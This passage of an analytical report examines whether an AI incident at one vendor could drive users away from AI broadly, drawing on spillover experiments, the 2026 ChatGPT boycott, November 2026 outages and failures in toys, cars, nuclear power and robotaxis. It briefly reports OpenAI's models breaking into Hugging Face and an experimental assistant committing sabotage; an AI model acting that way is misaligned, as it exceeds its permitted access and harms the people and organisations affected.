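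In the second experiment, Manoli and colleagues named the assistant Ezal and asked 684 participants about all AIs and all humans. After the sabotage, the rating of AIs in general was 3.61, against 2.51 in the neutral version. The rating of humans in general hardly moved, at 4.15 against 4.05. The rating of Ezal as an AI rose from 2.38 to 5.17, so a substantial share of the damage to its reputation, about 40%, carried over to AI as a whole. But participants still considered AIs in general less prone to immoral acts than humans, and the researchers did not ask whether anyone would stop using AI.

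Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran four more experiments in different settings for *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, and again found that people generalise more widely from an AI's error than from a comparable human error. They offer a different explanation, that people see AI as inflexible and unable to learn from its mistakes. Both this belief and perceived sameness could contribute, but they call for different responses after an incident. If people see all AI as the same, other vendors need to show how their models differ. If people think AI can't learn, a vendor would first have to convince them that it can fix the fault at all.

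Most of this research compares AI with humans, but a comparison with how people generalise from one airline or bank to the rest would be more useful for judging the risk of a run. Nobody who gives up on AI vendors after an incident has to choose between all AI and all humans.

### Which failures spread most

The wording of a news story may affect how far the damage spreads. In a further study with 299 participants, Longoni and colleagues attributed the same miscalculation to an algorithm, a person or a brand, then asked about another algorithm, person or brand. The ratings were 5.14 for the algorithm, 4.46 for the person and 4.21 for the brand. This suggests that a headline about "AI" would hurt the sector more than one that names the company. Trent argues that headlines tend to shift towards AI in general, but gives no count of them. Naming the company might also help less than the study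 suggests, because participants mostly assumed that people had made the brand's mistakes, and few readers would assume that about an AI vendor's model.

People also consider whether the cause of a failure lies in one company or the whole industry. Chang and Rim (2026), in *Systemic Attribution Explanation for Negative Crisis Spillover*, tested this with a fictional solar panel maker, BrightMingle, which had claimed 32% efficiency for panels that achieved only 13%. One group read only about this scandal. Another had first read an older article about similar deceptions by the same company, and a third had read that such deceptions were common throughout the industry.

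Participants assigned blame on a seven-point scale from the company to the industry. The article about the company's past moved answers 0.67 points towards the company, and the article about the industry moved them 0.60 points towards the industry. Participants who blamed the industry more also expected more trouble at other firms and trusted the industry less. A second experiment, in which the panels had only lost efficiency and nobody had lied, gave the same pattern, with shifts of 0.53 and 1.51 points. Each experiment had 209 participants.

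If this carries over to AI, a vendor with a terrible record is less of a danger to its rivals than one might expect, because people will blame that vendor for its next incident. Incidents at several vendors would be much worse. In the Bayesian example, too, the incident at C raised the chance of a common defect from 60% to 90%. The example can't show the effect of a bad record because it leaves out the possibility that A is unusually careless.

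The effects on trust were much smaller than those on blame. The article about the industry shifted blame towards it, which lowered trust in the industry by 0.16 points in the first experiment and 0.30 in the second. The experiments also deliberately used a product unfamiliar to most participants, solar panels, and opinions about an unfamiliar industry are probably easier to change than opinions about a tool people use every day.

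Wang and Laufer (2025) apply similar ideas to AI in *Managing spillover crises in the age of generative AI*. They argue that a crisis spreads when people readily associate other organisations with the one in trouble, and when the failure seems to reveal something about the whole category. They consider five kinds of AI failure especially likely to spread: misleading content, job losses, technical failures, breaches of privacy or security, and bias. In one of their cases, *Sports Illustrated* faced a scandal in 2023 over AI-generated articles under the names of invented authors, and other publishers that used AI, such as BuzzFeed, then came under scrutiny. In another, a car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, seriously injured a pedestrian. According to Wang and Laufer, some cities that were negotiating pilot projects with other robotaxi companies then suspended approvals.

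These cases show that spillovers from AI failures can happen, but not how often. Wang and Laufer chose them to illustrate crises that spread, and did not compare them with similar failures that affected only one company. The consequences were mostly official scrutiny and delays rather than customers leaving.

Their argument does help predict who is most exposed. They expect more damage to organisations that share an industry, country, organisation type or marketing message with the one in trouble. By that reasoning, an incident at OpenAI should hurt Anthropic more than it hurts a Chinese laboratory that publishes its models openly. The promotion of open-source tools after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 is at least consistent with this.

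The kind of mistake may also matter. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people assume AI finds the same things easy and hard as humans do. They gave ChatGPT 414 school mathematics questions. It got 82% right, against 67% for the average person, but its results were unrelated to how difficult people found each question. Other participants then predicted its performance. They lowered their expectations more after it failed an easy question than after it failed a hard one, although the easy failure was no more informative here. The model, GPT-3.5, is long obsolete, but the finding concerns the people making the predictions.

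Distrust could therefore spread further after an incident that looks absurd than after one that looks like an honest mistake, even if the underlying fault is no worse. In the example, users would then act as though the incident were more than six times as likely with a common defect as without one. This is an extrapolation, because Dreyfuss and Raux studied what people infer about a single model, not about its rivals.

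### Do people act on these judgements?

The experiments on judging one AI by another mostly record opinions. Longoni and colleagues came closest to behaviour when they asked participants whether they would apply for a public service after reading about a failure elsewhere. Participants who had read about an algorithm considered a service that used one, and those who had read about a person considered a service that used a person. Higher scores mean less willingness to apply, and 4 is the midpoint of the scale:

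| Service | After an algorithm's failure | After a person's failure |
|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 3.15 | 2.63 |
| Cash assistance for families | 3.97 | 2.93 |
| Help with consumer complaints | 4.36 | 3.56 |

In all three studies, participants were less willing to apply when an algorithm had failed. But for the two cash benefits, the average participant was still on the willing side of the midpoint, though only just for family assistance. In the analysis by Longoni and colleagues, expecting another failure explained only about 25% to 30% of the difference. Much of the rest may be a dislike of having an algorithm decide, which could have existed before the news.

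Two experiments measured what people did, and both involved a single tool. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents useless answers from Dewey, a real chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and parenting. Half of the parents saw answers that made sense as misunderstandings, such as advice on where to install a car seat in reply to a question about which brand to buy. The others saw equally useless but stranger answers, comparable to answering that question with advice on baby food.

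Afterwards, the parents could choose a link to the chatbot or one to parenting articles. Of those who had seen the stranger answers, 39% chose the chatbot, against 49% of the others. Only 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second went on to use it. The difference in link choice is fairly convincing, but the difference in later use is only about 6 people against 15 and could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

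In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. They then bid real money to use the tool on a new task, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively.

Participants reacted weakly to a large difference in quality. Someone who cared only about expected earnings and thought the tool would keep failing at the same rate would have bid up to 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents. Actual bids fell by 6 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so low bids after a single failure may partly reflect doubts about their own skill. But people who had just watched a tool fail half the time were still willing to pay for it.

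Anthis and colleagues also expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, as Dreyfuss and Raux's work would suggest. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that was not statistically significant. Anthis and colleagues suggest this may be because participants could see the pattern in the failures. People may put up with a tool that fails in odd places if they can tell where it will fail. An incident with a clear explanation might then do less damage than a mysterious one, even if the explanation is embarrassing.

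Spillovers should be weaker among real users than in these experiments, because participants in most of the studies knew nothing about the second system except that it was an algorithm. A company that has used Claude every day for a year has plenty of direct evidence about Claude, so a story about OpenAI should change its opinion less. Longoni and colleagues also ran their studies before ChatGPT's release, when few people could have named two AI vendors. But familiarity has not clearly ended spillovers, since Dai and colleagues still found them in 2026. Direct experience is also least helpful for judging the risk of rare disasters, because a year without trouble is weak evidence about how likely they are.

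A small shift in average opinion could still matter if many users are already close to leaving. In the example with B's customers, a fifth left because their values of b were within 2 points of the level at which leaving becomes worthwhile. If all of B's customers had started at 4, the same news would have driven none of them away. The experiments don't measure how close real users are to that level, so no one can convert a half-point shift on a seven-point scale into a number of cancelled contracts.

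The bidding experiment would be fairly easy to adapt. Researchers could show participants the failures of one vendor's tool and then take bids for a rival's, with a comparison group that had seen no failures. Participants who saw the failures should bid less than the comparison group if the spillover view is right, and more if users mainly switch vendors.

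## The case that users will switch or stay

Most consumers can switch to a rival chatbot more easily than they can give up AI, and many already have a rival's app on their phones. *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (Alberto, 2026) reports that one in five chatbot users has more than one chatbot app, up from one in twenty at the end of 2023. Businesses also change vendors, though more slowly. According to Alberto, OpenAI's share of company spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in early 2026, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%.

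The stay-or-leave model has not yet included switching. Suppose moving from vendor A to vendor B costs a customer 0.5, and giving up AI costs 1, as before. Moving is then better than giving up AI if B's product is worth more than −0.5. In the spillover example, an incident did 20 units of harm, and even a customer who was certain that all models share a defect would raise their estimate of B's yearly incident rate only from 10% to 30%. That lowers the value of B's product by 4. A customer who valued it at 4 before the news would now value it at 0 and would still move to B.

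Switching can stop a run only if the rival's own customers stay. They stay in that example because c, the loss from others leaving, is zero. With c at 8, a smaller fall in b, from 4 to 2, was enough to drive out B's own customers, and A's customers would then have little reason to move there.

The shortage of computing capacity would also limit a mass move. The American Bazaar (2026) cites estimates from Sensor Tower, which tracks app use, that ChatGPT had over 1.1 billion monthly users in mid-2026, Google's Gemini 662 million and Claude 245 million. Assuming none of ChatGPT's users already used Gemini or Claude, those two would have to serve about 12% more people if a tenth of ChatGPT's users switched, and more than twice as many people as before if all of them did. Some newcomers would have to wait, leaving them without a chatbot for a time even though they still wanted one.

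### Using what one distrusts

People also go on using tools that they don't trust. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of 1,397 American adults, measured trust and use together and repeated several questions from a year earlier:

| Share of American adults who | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Have used AI to research a topic | 37% | 51% |
| Have used AI to analyse data | 17% | 27% |
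| Have never used AI tools | 33% | 27% |
| Expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives | 44% | 55% |

Only 21% thought they could trust information from AI most or almost all of the time, about the same as in 2025. Use of AI therefore rose while trust in it stayed low and general opinion of it got worse.

Other polls from 2026 show a similar pattern. YouGov (2026) found in February that 63% of Americans had used AI and 58% had little or no trust in it. In an NBC News poll reported by Fortune (2026), 26% of registered voters had a positive view of AI and 46% had a negative one. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell slightly, from 31% to 27%. Among adults under 30, it fell from 30% to 20%, although that generation has taken up AI readily.

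Some of this distrust comes from people who have never used AI and so can't stop using it. In another poll, in March, YouGov (2026) found that 62% of those who had seen AI used but never used it themselves expected it to have mostly or entirely negative effects on society, compared with 47% of all respondents. But non-users can't account for most of the distrust. In the Quinnipiac poll, 76% of adults trusted AI only some of the time or hardly ever, and 27% had never used it. Even if every non-user distrusted AI, nearly half of all adults would still have used it and distrusted it.

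However, people who "have used" AI include those who only once asked a chatbot for a recipe, and they would lose little by stopping. Only 23% of respondents in YouGov's February poll used AI regularly.

Low trust could make users calmer after an incident, because bad news surprises them less. In the spillover example, an incident at A lowered b by 2 for users who initially thought there was a 20% chance of a common defect. Users who already thought the chance was 80% would raise their estimate of B's yearly incident rate only from 25% to about 29%, which lowers b by about 0.8. But these distrustful users start with a b that is 3 lower, so a smaller drop would be enough to make leaving sensible.

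### The exodus from ChatGPT

The largest public departure from an AI product so far began on 28 February 2026. The day before, the Trump administration had ordered government agencies to stop using Claude, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon, the US defence department, use it for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, gives Sensor Tower's estimates of what American users did next:

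| Change on the previous day | Friday 27 February | Saturday 28 February | Sunday 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| ChatGPT daily users | – | −13% | −5% |
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | – |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |

The most widely repeated figure was that uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on the Saturday. This compares one day's uninstalls with the previous day's, so 1,000 on Friday would have become about 3,950 on Saturday. It doesn't measure the share of users who left. Sensor Tower found that uninstalls averaged three times their usual level over the four days to 3 March. If, for illustration, one user in a thousand deletes ChatGPT on an ordinary day, that would amount to about eight extra days' worth of uninstalls, or 0.8% of users.

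The other figures also look milder on inspection. ChatGPT downloads had jumped on the Friday, so Sunday's were only about 6% below Thursday's. Daily users fell by about 17% over the weekend but were just 2% down on the previous week, so most of that fall was probably the normal weekend lull. Website visits were 17% down on the previous week, a larger fall, though that comparison may be between a Sunday and a Monday.

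Claude's downloads roughly doubled in two days, but this required few people to leave ChatGPT. Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's. If 1% of that audience had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%. Anthropic had also made switching easier with a feature that imports a user's saved memory.

QuitGPT, the campaign behind much of the boycott, published totals that are a poor measure of how many users left. According to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026), its figure of more than 1.5 million included people who had shared a boycott message or registered on its website, as well as those who had cancelled a subscription. The campaign later claimed 2.5 million, but Alberto points out that even this is less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users at the time.

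These users objected to a political choice, and nothing suggested that ChatGPT had stopped working properly. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* found people on social media also citing a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group that supports Trump. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". None of this gave people a reason to doubt Gemini, whose downloads rose by 9% over the same two days, compared with a usual daily average of 2%. The episode is good evidence that consumers can switch quickly, but what they would do after a technical failure is a different question, on which it is weak evidence.

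### How long the effect lasted

The wave of ChatGPT uninstalls took about two months to subside. Futurism cites Sensor Tower estimates that uninstalls were 413% higher in March than a year earlier and 132% higher in April. ChatGPT had also grown, and TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) puts the increase in its monthly users at 62% over the year to June. After a rough adjustment for that growth, a user was about three times as likely to delete the app in March as a year earlier, and 1.4 times as likely in April.

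New users kept arriving. Appfigures' *ChatGPT at 3* (2026) estimates that people downloaded the app 1.76 million times a day in March and 1.77 million in April. Users spent $301 million in the app in April, 34% more than a year earlier. Appfigures' total of $1.3 billion for January to April implies an average of about $330 million a month from January to March, so spending may have dipped slightly in April, unless the April figure leaves out the last days of the month.

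The boycott's effect on ChatGPT's market share is harder to isolate because the share was already falling. *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly brief from the app-tracking firm Apptopia, reports that ChatGPT's share of daily users among seven leading chatbot apps in the US fell from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026. In Apptopia's next brief, ChatGPT's share was down to 38.7% in March, while Claude's had risen from about 4% to 10%.

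The change in the total matters more for judging whether there was a run, and the total grew by 5% from February to March. With the February total set to 100, ChatGPT fell from 42 to about 41 and Claude rose from 4 to about 10.5. Claude gained more than four times what ChatGPT lost, so users were not withdrawing from AI overall.

Much of it wasn't switching either. In May, 65.8% of Claude's mobile users also used ChatGPT, up from 58.3% in January, and Apptopia concluded that Claude was not taking ChatGPT's customers on mobile. Anyone who opened both apps on the same day counts twice in the total, which alone could explain the 5% growth. But Apptopia also estimated the share of people using any AI app, which rose from 32.1% to 35.0% between December and April.

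Apptopia's data suggest that casual users routinely leave. Half drop out each month, and about a quarter of those who have dropped out return the next month. Almost none of the heaviest users leave. A run among casual users would therefore be easy to start and reverse, and hard to distinguish from an ordinary month unless it was very large.

The summer of 2026 fits the sceptics' case less well, because people left without moving to a rival. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), the September brief, found that daily users of the leading US apps other than Microsoft's Copilot had fallen for three months in a row, to 13.9% below their May peak. Claude's were 12.4% below their peak in June, the month in which Anthropic suspended two of its models. Apptopia doubted that anger about data centres had affected app use, since use was still higher than a year earlier and the remaining users were spending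 more time on the apps. School and university holidays might explain some of the fall.

A real AI failure also occurred that summer, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. If that had frightened consumers, the decline in daily users should have become steeper. It slowed to 3.4% in August, from an average of about 5.6% in each of the previous two months. Worldwide revenue from generative AI apps in the third quarter was 103% higher than a year earlier, according to *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰* (吳, 2026). This only mildly supports the view that people keep using AI after a failure, because most consumers had probably never heard of Hugging Face and the break-in did them no obvious harm.

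### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, several systems that Americans rely on failed within about a week. Microsoft's email and other services went down. On 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the country for more than four hours. A few days later, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase had outages, as did an internal communications system at the National Security Agency. Downdetector, a website where people report outages, received 6.4 million reports from the US in a week, according to *The whole internet screams at once* (Gioino, 2026). Downdetector's research chief nevertheless described the failures as "a bit of a coincidence" and said the trend was downward.

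AI quickly became the chief suspect, as Mathis (2026), in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, observed. The explanations that followed give it a much smaller role:

| Outage | Explanation from those responsible | AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A recent network change exposed a fault from an earlier upgrade | None, according to Microsoft |
| National ground stop | An upgrade overloaded old air-traffic equipment | None, according to officials |
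| Banks and the NSA | Staff rushed out security patches that broke other things | AI had found the flaws that staff were patching |

Suspicion about the ground stop centred on SMART, an AI system that the FAA had extended to the whole country three days earlier. Ortutay and Funk (2026) explain in *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* that it combines about 200 streams of data, such as weather and flight paths, to predict congestion. Specialists near Washington use it to send recommendations to the FAA's command centre, and people decide whether to follow them. Democrats in Congress had asked in October for an audit, partly because air-traffic staff had received little training on the system.

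Government officials and the company that makes SMART both denied that SMART had caused the ground stop. They have an interest in saying so, and an independent finding would be more convincing, but their account is plausible. ABC News' *Could everything be broken?* (2026) reports that the overloaded equipment caused gaps in radar and communications, which a tool that only gives advice would not normally do. SMART's connection to the older systems could have overloaded them, but the company specifically denied that too.

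The evidence for AI's part in the bank outages is better. According to Forlini, a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked those outages and the NSA's to botched patches, and bank chiefs and the NSA reportedly told Congress the same. *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reports that Brian Moynihan, the bank's chief executive, then gave a similar explanation in public. The bank had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in fixing flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. One security specialist told Forlini that staff couldn't fully test every update because there were too many and attackers might exploit the flaws first.

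On this account, the AI worked as intended and people struggled to keep up. That gives a bank little reason to abandon AI, since attackers would keep using it to find the same flaws. The loss from leaving, s, is therefore probably high for security tools and rises as attackers' AI improves. Such an incident could even increase the use of AI.

### What users did after the outages

YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026) reports that 65% of respondents to a poll on 20–23 November were worried about major cyberattacks. Mathis's article mentions a "panic-buying spree".

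ChatGPT's user numbers show no sign of an exodus. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026) summarises a report by the newsletter Big Technology that the service had 1.2 billion weekly users at the start of November. A month later, OpenAI told reporters that it had over 1.2 billion weekly users, more than 100 million of them paying, compared with 50 million individual subscribers in February (Bloomberg figures, relayed in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*).

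These are rounded, worldwide totals from the company, so a loss of tens of millions of users in the US might not show up in them. They also suggest that growth slowed. ChatGPT had added 200 million weekly users in the two months before November, and at that pace it would have reached 1.3 billion by December. The outages might have contributed to the slowdown, but OpenAI's revenue had stalled before they began.

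Consumer totals are weak evidence about businesses, which provide most of Anthropic's revenue. The closest evidence about businesses is that some American banks restricted their AI agents that month, but not in response to the outages.

Investors still put $81 billion into Anthropic's flotation, and the shares began trading on 19 November, six days after the ground stop. This is weak evidence about users. An investor who saw a 10% chance of a run that would halve Anthropic's value should pay only about 5% less for the shares, and could still be eager to buy. Investors were also paying for many years of expected profits, and had no way of knowing how many customers had cancelled that week. Before the flotation, CNBC reported that Anthropic's prospectus would list public dislike of its product as a risk.

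### What a severe failure would change

Neither event involved a severe failure that investigators had traced to AI and found in several vendors' models, so people who expect a run can accept this evidence. A boycott over a military contract does not lower b for other vendors' customers, and the later account of the bank outages showed AI finding flaws that people had missed. The coordination and spillover views and the view that users switch or carry on all predict roughly what happened.

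The November outages are weak evidence against the idea that something as slight as the false newspaper story in Diamond's account of bank runs could start a run. For several days many Americans suspected that AI had grounded the country's aircraft, yet users did not leave ChatGPT in large numbers. But the suspicion concerned a specialised tool from a small company, and few people would have seen it as a reason to stop using a chatbot.

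A severe failure would also remove much of the protection that a second app provides. In the spillover example, an incident at A raised the expected incident rate at B by 10 percentage points. If an incident did more than 50 units of harm instead of 20, and customers still valued B's product at 4 beforehand, the same rise would push b below −1. B's customers would then give up AI even if nobody else did, and A's customers would not move to B.

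Users might respond to such a failure by giving up only the most dangerous uses. A hospital could stop using AI to recommend drug doses but keep using it to write letters. The boycott and the outages don't show how many users would separate uses in this way, because neither gave them a reason to.

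## What single accidents did to other industries

Toys, cars, nuclear reactors, aircraft and robotaxis have all had severe failures that investigators traced to the product itself, and we can see what happened to competitors.

### When rivals lost sales too

American safety officials announced 82 toy recalls in 2007, up from 38 in 2006. About half were for lead, and 95% involved toys from China. In *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2009) found that manufacturers with no recalls sold about 25% fewer toys for babies and preschool children at Christmas 2007 than at Christmas 2005. Having no recalls gave manufacturers little protection. Mattel had 12 recalls, and its sales fell by 18% from the previous Christmas, adjusted for how well its toys had sold early in the year. On the same measure, sales across the whole market fell by 25%,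 and those of Tomy and Russ Berrie, which had no recalls, fell further.

Parents did distinguish between products, though. RC2, a smaller toy maker, recalled 1.5 million Thomas the Tank Engine toys in June because of lead paint. Mattel recalled 967,000 toys in August, including figures of the cartoon character Dora the Explorer. The adjusted Christmas sales changed as follows:

| Toys | Change from 2006 to 2007 |
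|---|---|
| RC2's Thomas vehicles | −58.5% |
| Other makers' Thomas vehicles | −42.9% |
| Mattel's Dora figures and playsets | −53% |
| Other makers' Dora toys of different kinds | More than +40% |

Thomas trains from different companies look similar, so a parent could easily mistake another company's train for a recalled one or suspect that it has the same paint. A parent is unlikely to confuse a Dora umbrella with a painted figure. This fits the laboratory finding that people generalise from one algorithm to another mainly when they think the two are alike.

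In an October 2007 poll, 45% of American adults said they would avoid toys from China. They had little chance to do so, because the share of toys for young children that came from elsewhere never exceeded 5%, and in 2007 it was at the bottom of its usual range. Parents worried about lead could more easily buy something other than a toy. Video game sales rose by about 43% that year, while book sales were flat.

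Freedman and colleagues say they cannot prove that the recalls caused the general decline, and a recession began in the US that December. But video games sold strongly, which makes a general shortage of money a less convincing explanation. The study's sales data end in December, so they can't show how long the decline lasted.

The Volkswagen scandal hurt other carmakers from the same country. In September 2015, American regulators revealed that VW had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, estimate that the scandal lowered the value buyers placed on other German makers' cars by an average of $2,057 and cut those makers' annual sales by 34.6%. On a $50,000 car, $2,057 is about 4% of the price. A drop that small could reduce sales this much only if most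 of the lost buyers were already close to choosing another car.

The sales estimate seems too large, though there is better evidence that rivals suffered than there is on how much. BMW and Mercedes-Benz together sold only about 5% fewer cars in the US in 2016 than in 2015. If the scandal cut their 2016 sales by 34.6%, those sales would otherwise have grown by about 45% in a flat market.

Buyers who avoided German cars still bought cars. Americans bought about 17.5 million new cars and light trucks in both years, close to a record. The scandal therefore supports the spillover view among German carmakers and the switching view for the car industry as a whole. An AI failure could have a similar effect if users came to distrust one country's models, or one type of model, and switched to others.

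It was also reasonable to suspect Mercedes-Benz. Its parent company, Daimler, agreed in 2020 to pay about $1.5 billion to settle American claims that it had cheated on diesel car emissions.

### When governments decided for everyone

After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan melted down. Governments made nearly all the subsequent decisions to withdraw from nuclear power, since most households can't refuse the nuclear part of their electricity supply.

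Japan had 54 reactors before the 2011 Fukushima accident. Those still running afterwards shut down one by one for routine inspections, politicians would not let them restart, and by May 2012 none was operating. Two ran again for about a year, but lasting restarts began only in August 2015. By the end of 2024, 14 reactors had restarted.

Germany ordered its seven oldest reactors to shut down within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011. That summer its parliament voted to close all 17 by the end of 2022, and the last three closed in April 2023. France, which got about three quarters of its electricity from nuclear power, kept its reactors running, as did the US and South Korea. China stopped approving new plants for about a year and a half but left the existing ones running.

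These governments had all seen the same accident, so something else must explain the differences between them. In the stay-or-leave model, s is the loss from leaving, and France's was much higher than Germany's. Germany was also already close to leaving. It had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and had extended its reactors' lives only a few months before Fukushima.

China responded to a robotaxi failure in 2026 much as it had to Fukushima. On 31 March, more than 100 Baidu robotaxis stalled in Wuhan. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) reports that regulators then stopped issuing new permits. Under the freeze, no company could add robotaxis to its fleet or expand into more cities, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. Two rivals, Pony.ai and WeRide,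 said their existing services were running normally. Baidu's shares fell as much as 3.9% and the rivals' around 2%, so investors expected the rivals to suffer as well.

A freeze of this kind doesn't require an accident. Regulators imposed an earlier one from late 2024 to early 2025 to calm the public after people in Wuhan protested that Baidu's robotaxis would put taxi drivers out of work (The Edge Singapore, 2026).

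### When the damage stayed with one producer

California handled a much worse robotaxi accident by suspending only the company responsible. In October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a Cruise robotaxi stopped on top of the victim. It then tried to pull over, dragging the person another 20 feet. The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits mainly because the company's cars were not safe for the public and it had misrepresented safety information, according to the *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023) pointed out that the department did not mention Cruise's main competitor, Waymo, which kept its permits.

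Cruise never recovered. Our World in Data's *Total monthly distance traveled by passengers in California’s driverless taxis* (2026) notes that Cruise was still reporting zero trips in mid-2024, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December.

Waymo's paid trips in California, as listed in *Visualizing Waymo’s Rise In Ridership*, show at most a brief pause:

| Month in 2023 | Waymo's paid trips | Change on previous month |
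|---|---|---|
| September | 38,473 | +205% |
| October | 56,499 | +47% |
| November | 56,905 | +1% |
| December | 72,595 | +28% |

The number of trips could have stayed flat in November because passengers were nervous, or equally because Waymo was short of cars. Waymo had a waiting list in San Francisco until June 2024, so if some passengers stopped riding out of fear, others on the list could have taken their places without changing the number of trips. The figures show that Waymo's business survived, but they are weaker evidence of how many people came to distrust robotaxis.

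Waymo gave 1,528,823 rides in California in September 2026, about 27 times as many as in the month of the Cruise accident (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). By then it operated in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It is doubtful how much of this growth Waymo owes to Cruise's departure. Passengers travelled less than half a million miles a month in California's driverless taxis until mid-2024, according to Our World in Data, so they did not rush from Cruise to Waymo.

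Waymo's own failures have led to an even narrower response. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026 after several drove into a construction zone. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere it offered them, but kept serving ordinary streets. An earlier freeway pause, which began in May, had done little lasting damage. Hubbard calculates that weekly rides in July and August were about 9% below their June level, but they reached a record in September. This is some evidence that a regulator, at least, can ban the most dangerous use of an AI product without ending its other uses.

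Boeing's 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and again in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a flight-control system repeatedly pushed the nose down. Regulators around the world grounded the plane after the second crash, and the American ban lasted 20 months. World air travel still grew by about 4% in 2019. Similarly, Freedman and colleagues cite an older study of airline crashes, by Borenstein and Zimmerman, as finding little or no effect on demand.

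Airbus gained little at first. Boeing delivered 380 aircraft in 2019, down from 806 the year before, while Airbus went from 800 to 863. Those 63 extra deliveries equalled about 15% of Boeing's shortfall. Airbus already had years of orders to fill, and most airlines preferred to wait for the planes they had ordered from Boeing. Scarce computing capacity could similarly limit how many of a rival's customers an AI vendor can take on.

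### What separated the outcomes

Four conditions could explain why some failures hurt rivals and others did not. For Volkswagen, the sector here means German carmakers.

| Case | Did people see the cause as common to all? | Could buyers tell producers apart? | Was there a substitute outside the sector? | Did regulators act on everyone? | What happened to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toys | Largely | Poorly | Yes | Only from 2008, with a new law | Lost sales |
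| Volkswagen | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Lost sales |
| Nuclear power in Japan | Yes | Hardly | Yes, mainly imported fuel | Yes | Shut down for years |
| 737 MAX | No | Airlines could | Few | No | Gained slightly |
| Cruise | Mostly not | Yes | Yes | No | Kept growing |
| Baidu | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes, on new permits | Could not expand |

Substitutes matter less than one might expect. Cruise's passengers could have called an ordinary taxi, yet Waymo's business kept growing. Knowing the producers' names is also not enough to stop one company's failure from hurting another, since few people confuse a BMW with a Volkswagen.

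Rivals suffered most when people thought the cause was common to the whole industry or when regulators acted against the whole industry. These two conditions are hard to separate, because regulators are more likely to restrict an industry when they suspect all its products have the same fault. Six cases are also far too few to measure the effect of four conditions, so this ranking is a judgement.

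If it is right, investigators' explanation for an AI failure could matter more than the amount of harm. A failure they traced to a training method used by every vendor would resemble the toy recalls, while one they traced to a company ignoring its own safety tests would look more like Cruise. A worried government might also find it easier to freeze new uses of AI, as China did with robotaxis, than to switch off systems that people already depend on. A freeze would hurt vendors' growth without causing a run.

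### Did departures cause further departures?

The size of a fall in sales can't show whether customers were reacting to news or to each other. Suppose b, the benefit of staying, is spread evenly among users from −1 to 9 and s is 1, as for vendor B's customers in the spillover example. Then bad news lowers everyone's b by 2.5. If c, the loss from others leaving, is zero, a quarter of users leave, about the same as the fall in toy sales. If c is positive, others then follow. The final share L solves L = (2.5 + cL)/10, up to a maximum of 100%:

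| c | Share who leave in the end |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 4 | 42% |
| 6 | 63% |
| 8 | 100% |

Milder news could also cause the same 25% fall. If b fell by only 1.5, 15% of users would leave at first, and with c at 4 the total would grow to 25%.

For toys, a shared reaction to news seems much more likely. A toy is no less useful to a child because other parents have stopped buying it, so c should be close to zero. Sales also fell more when press coverage was heavier. Freedman and colleagues found no measurable effect on a manufacturer's sales of the recalled type of toy when fewer than ten news articles mentioned the recall within 30 days. When more than 100 did, sales were about 35% lower. But the heavily covered recalls were all Mattel's, so the difference may partly reflect something about Mattel.

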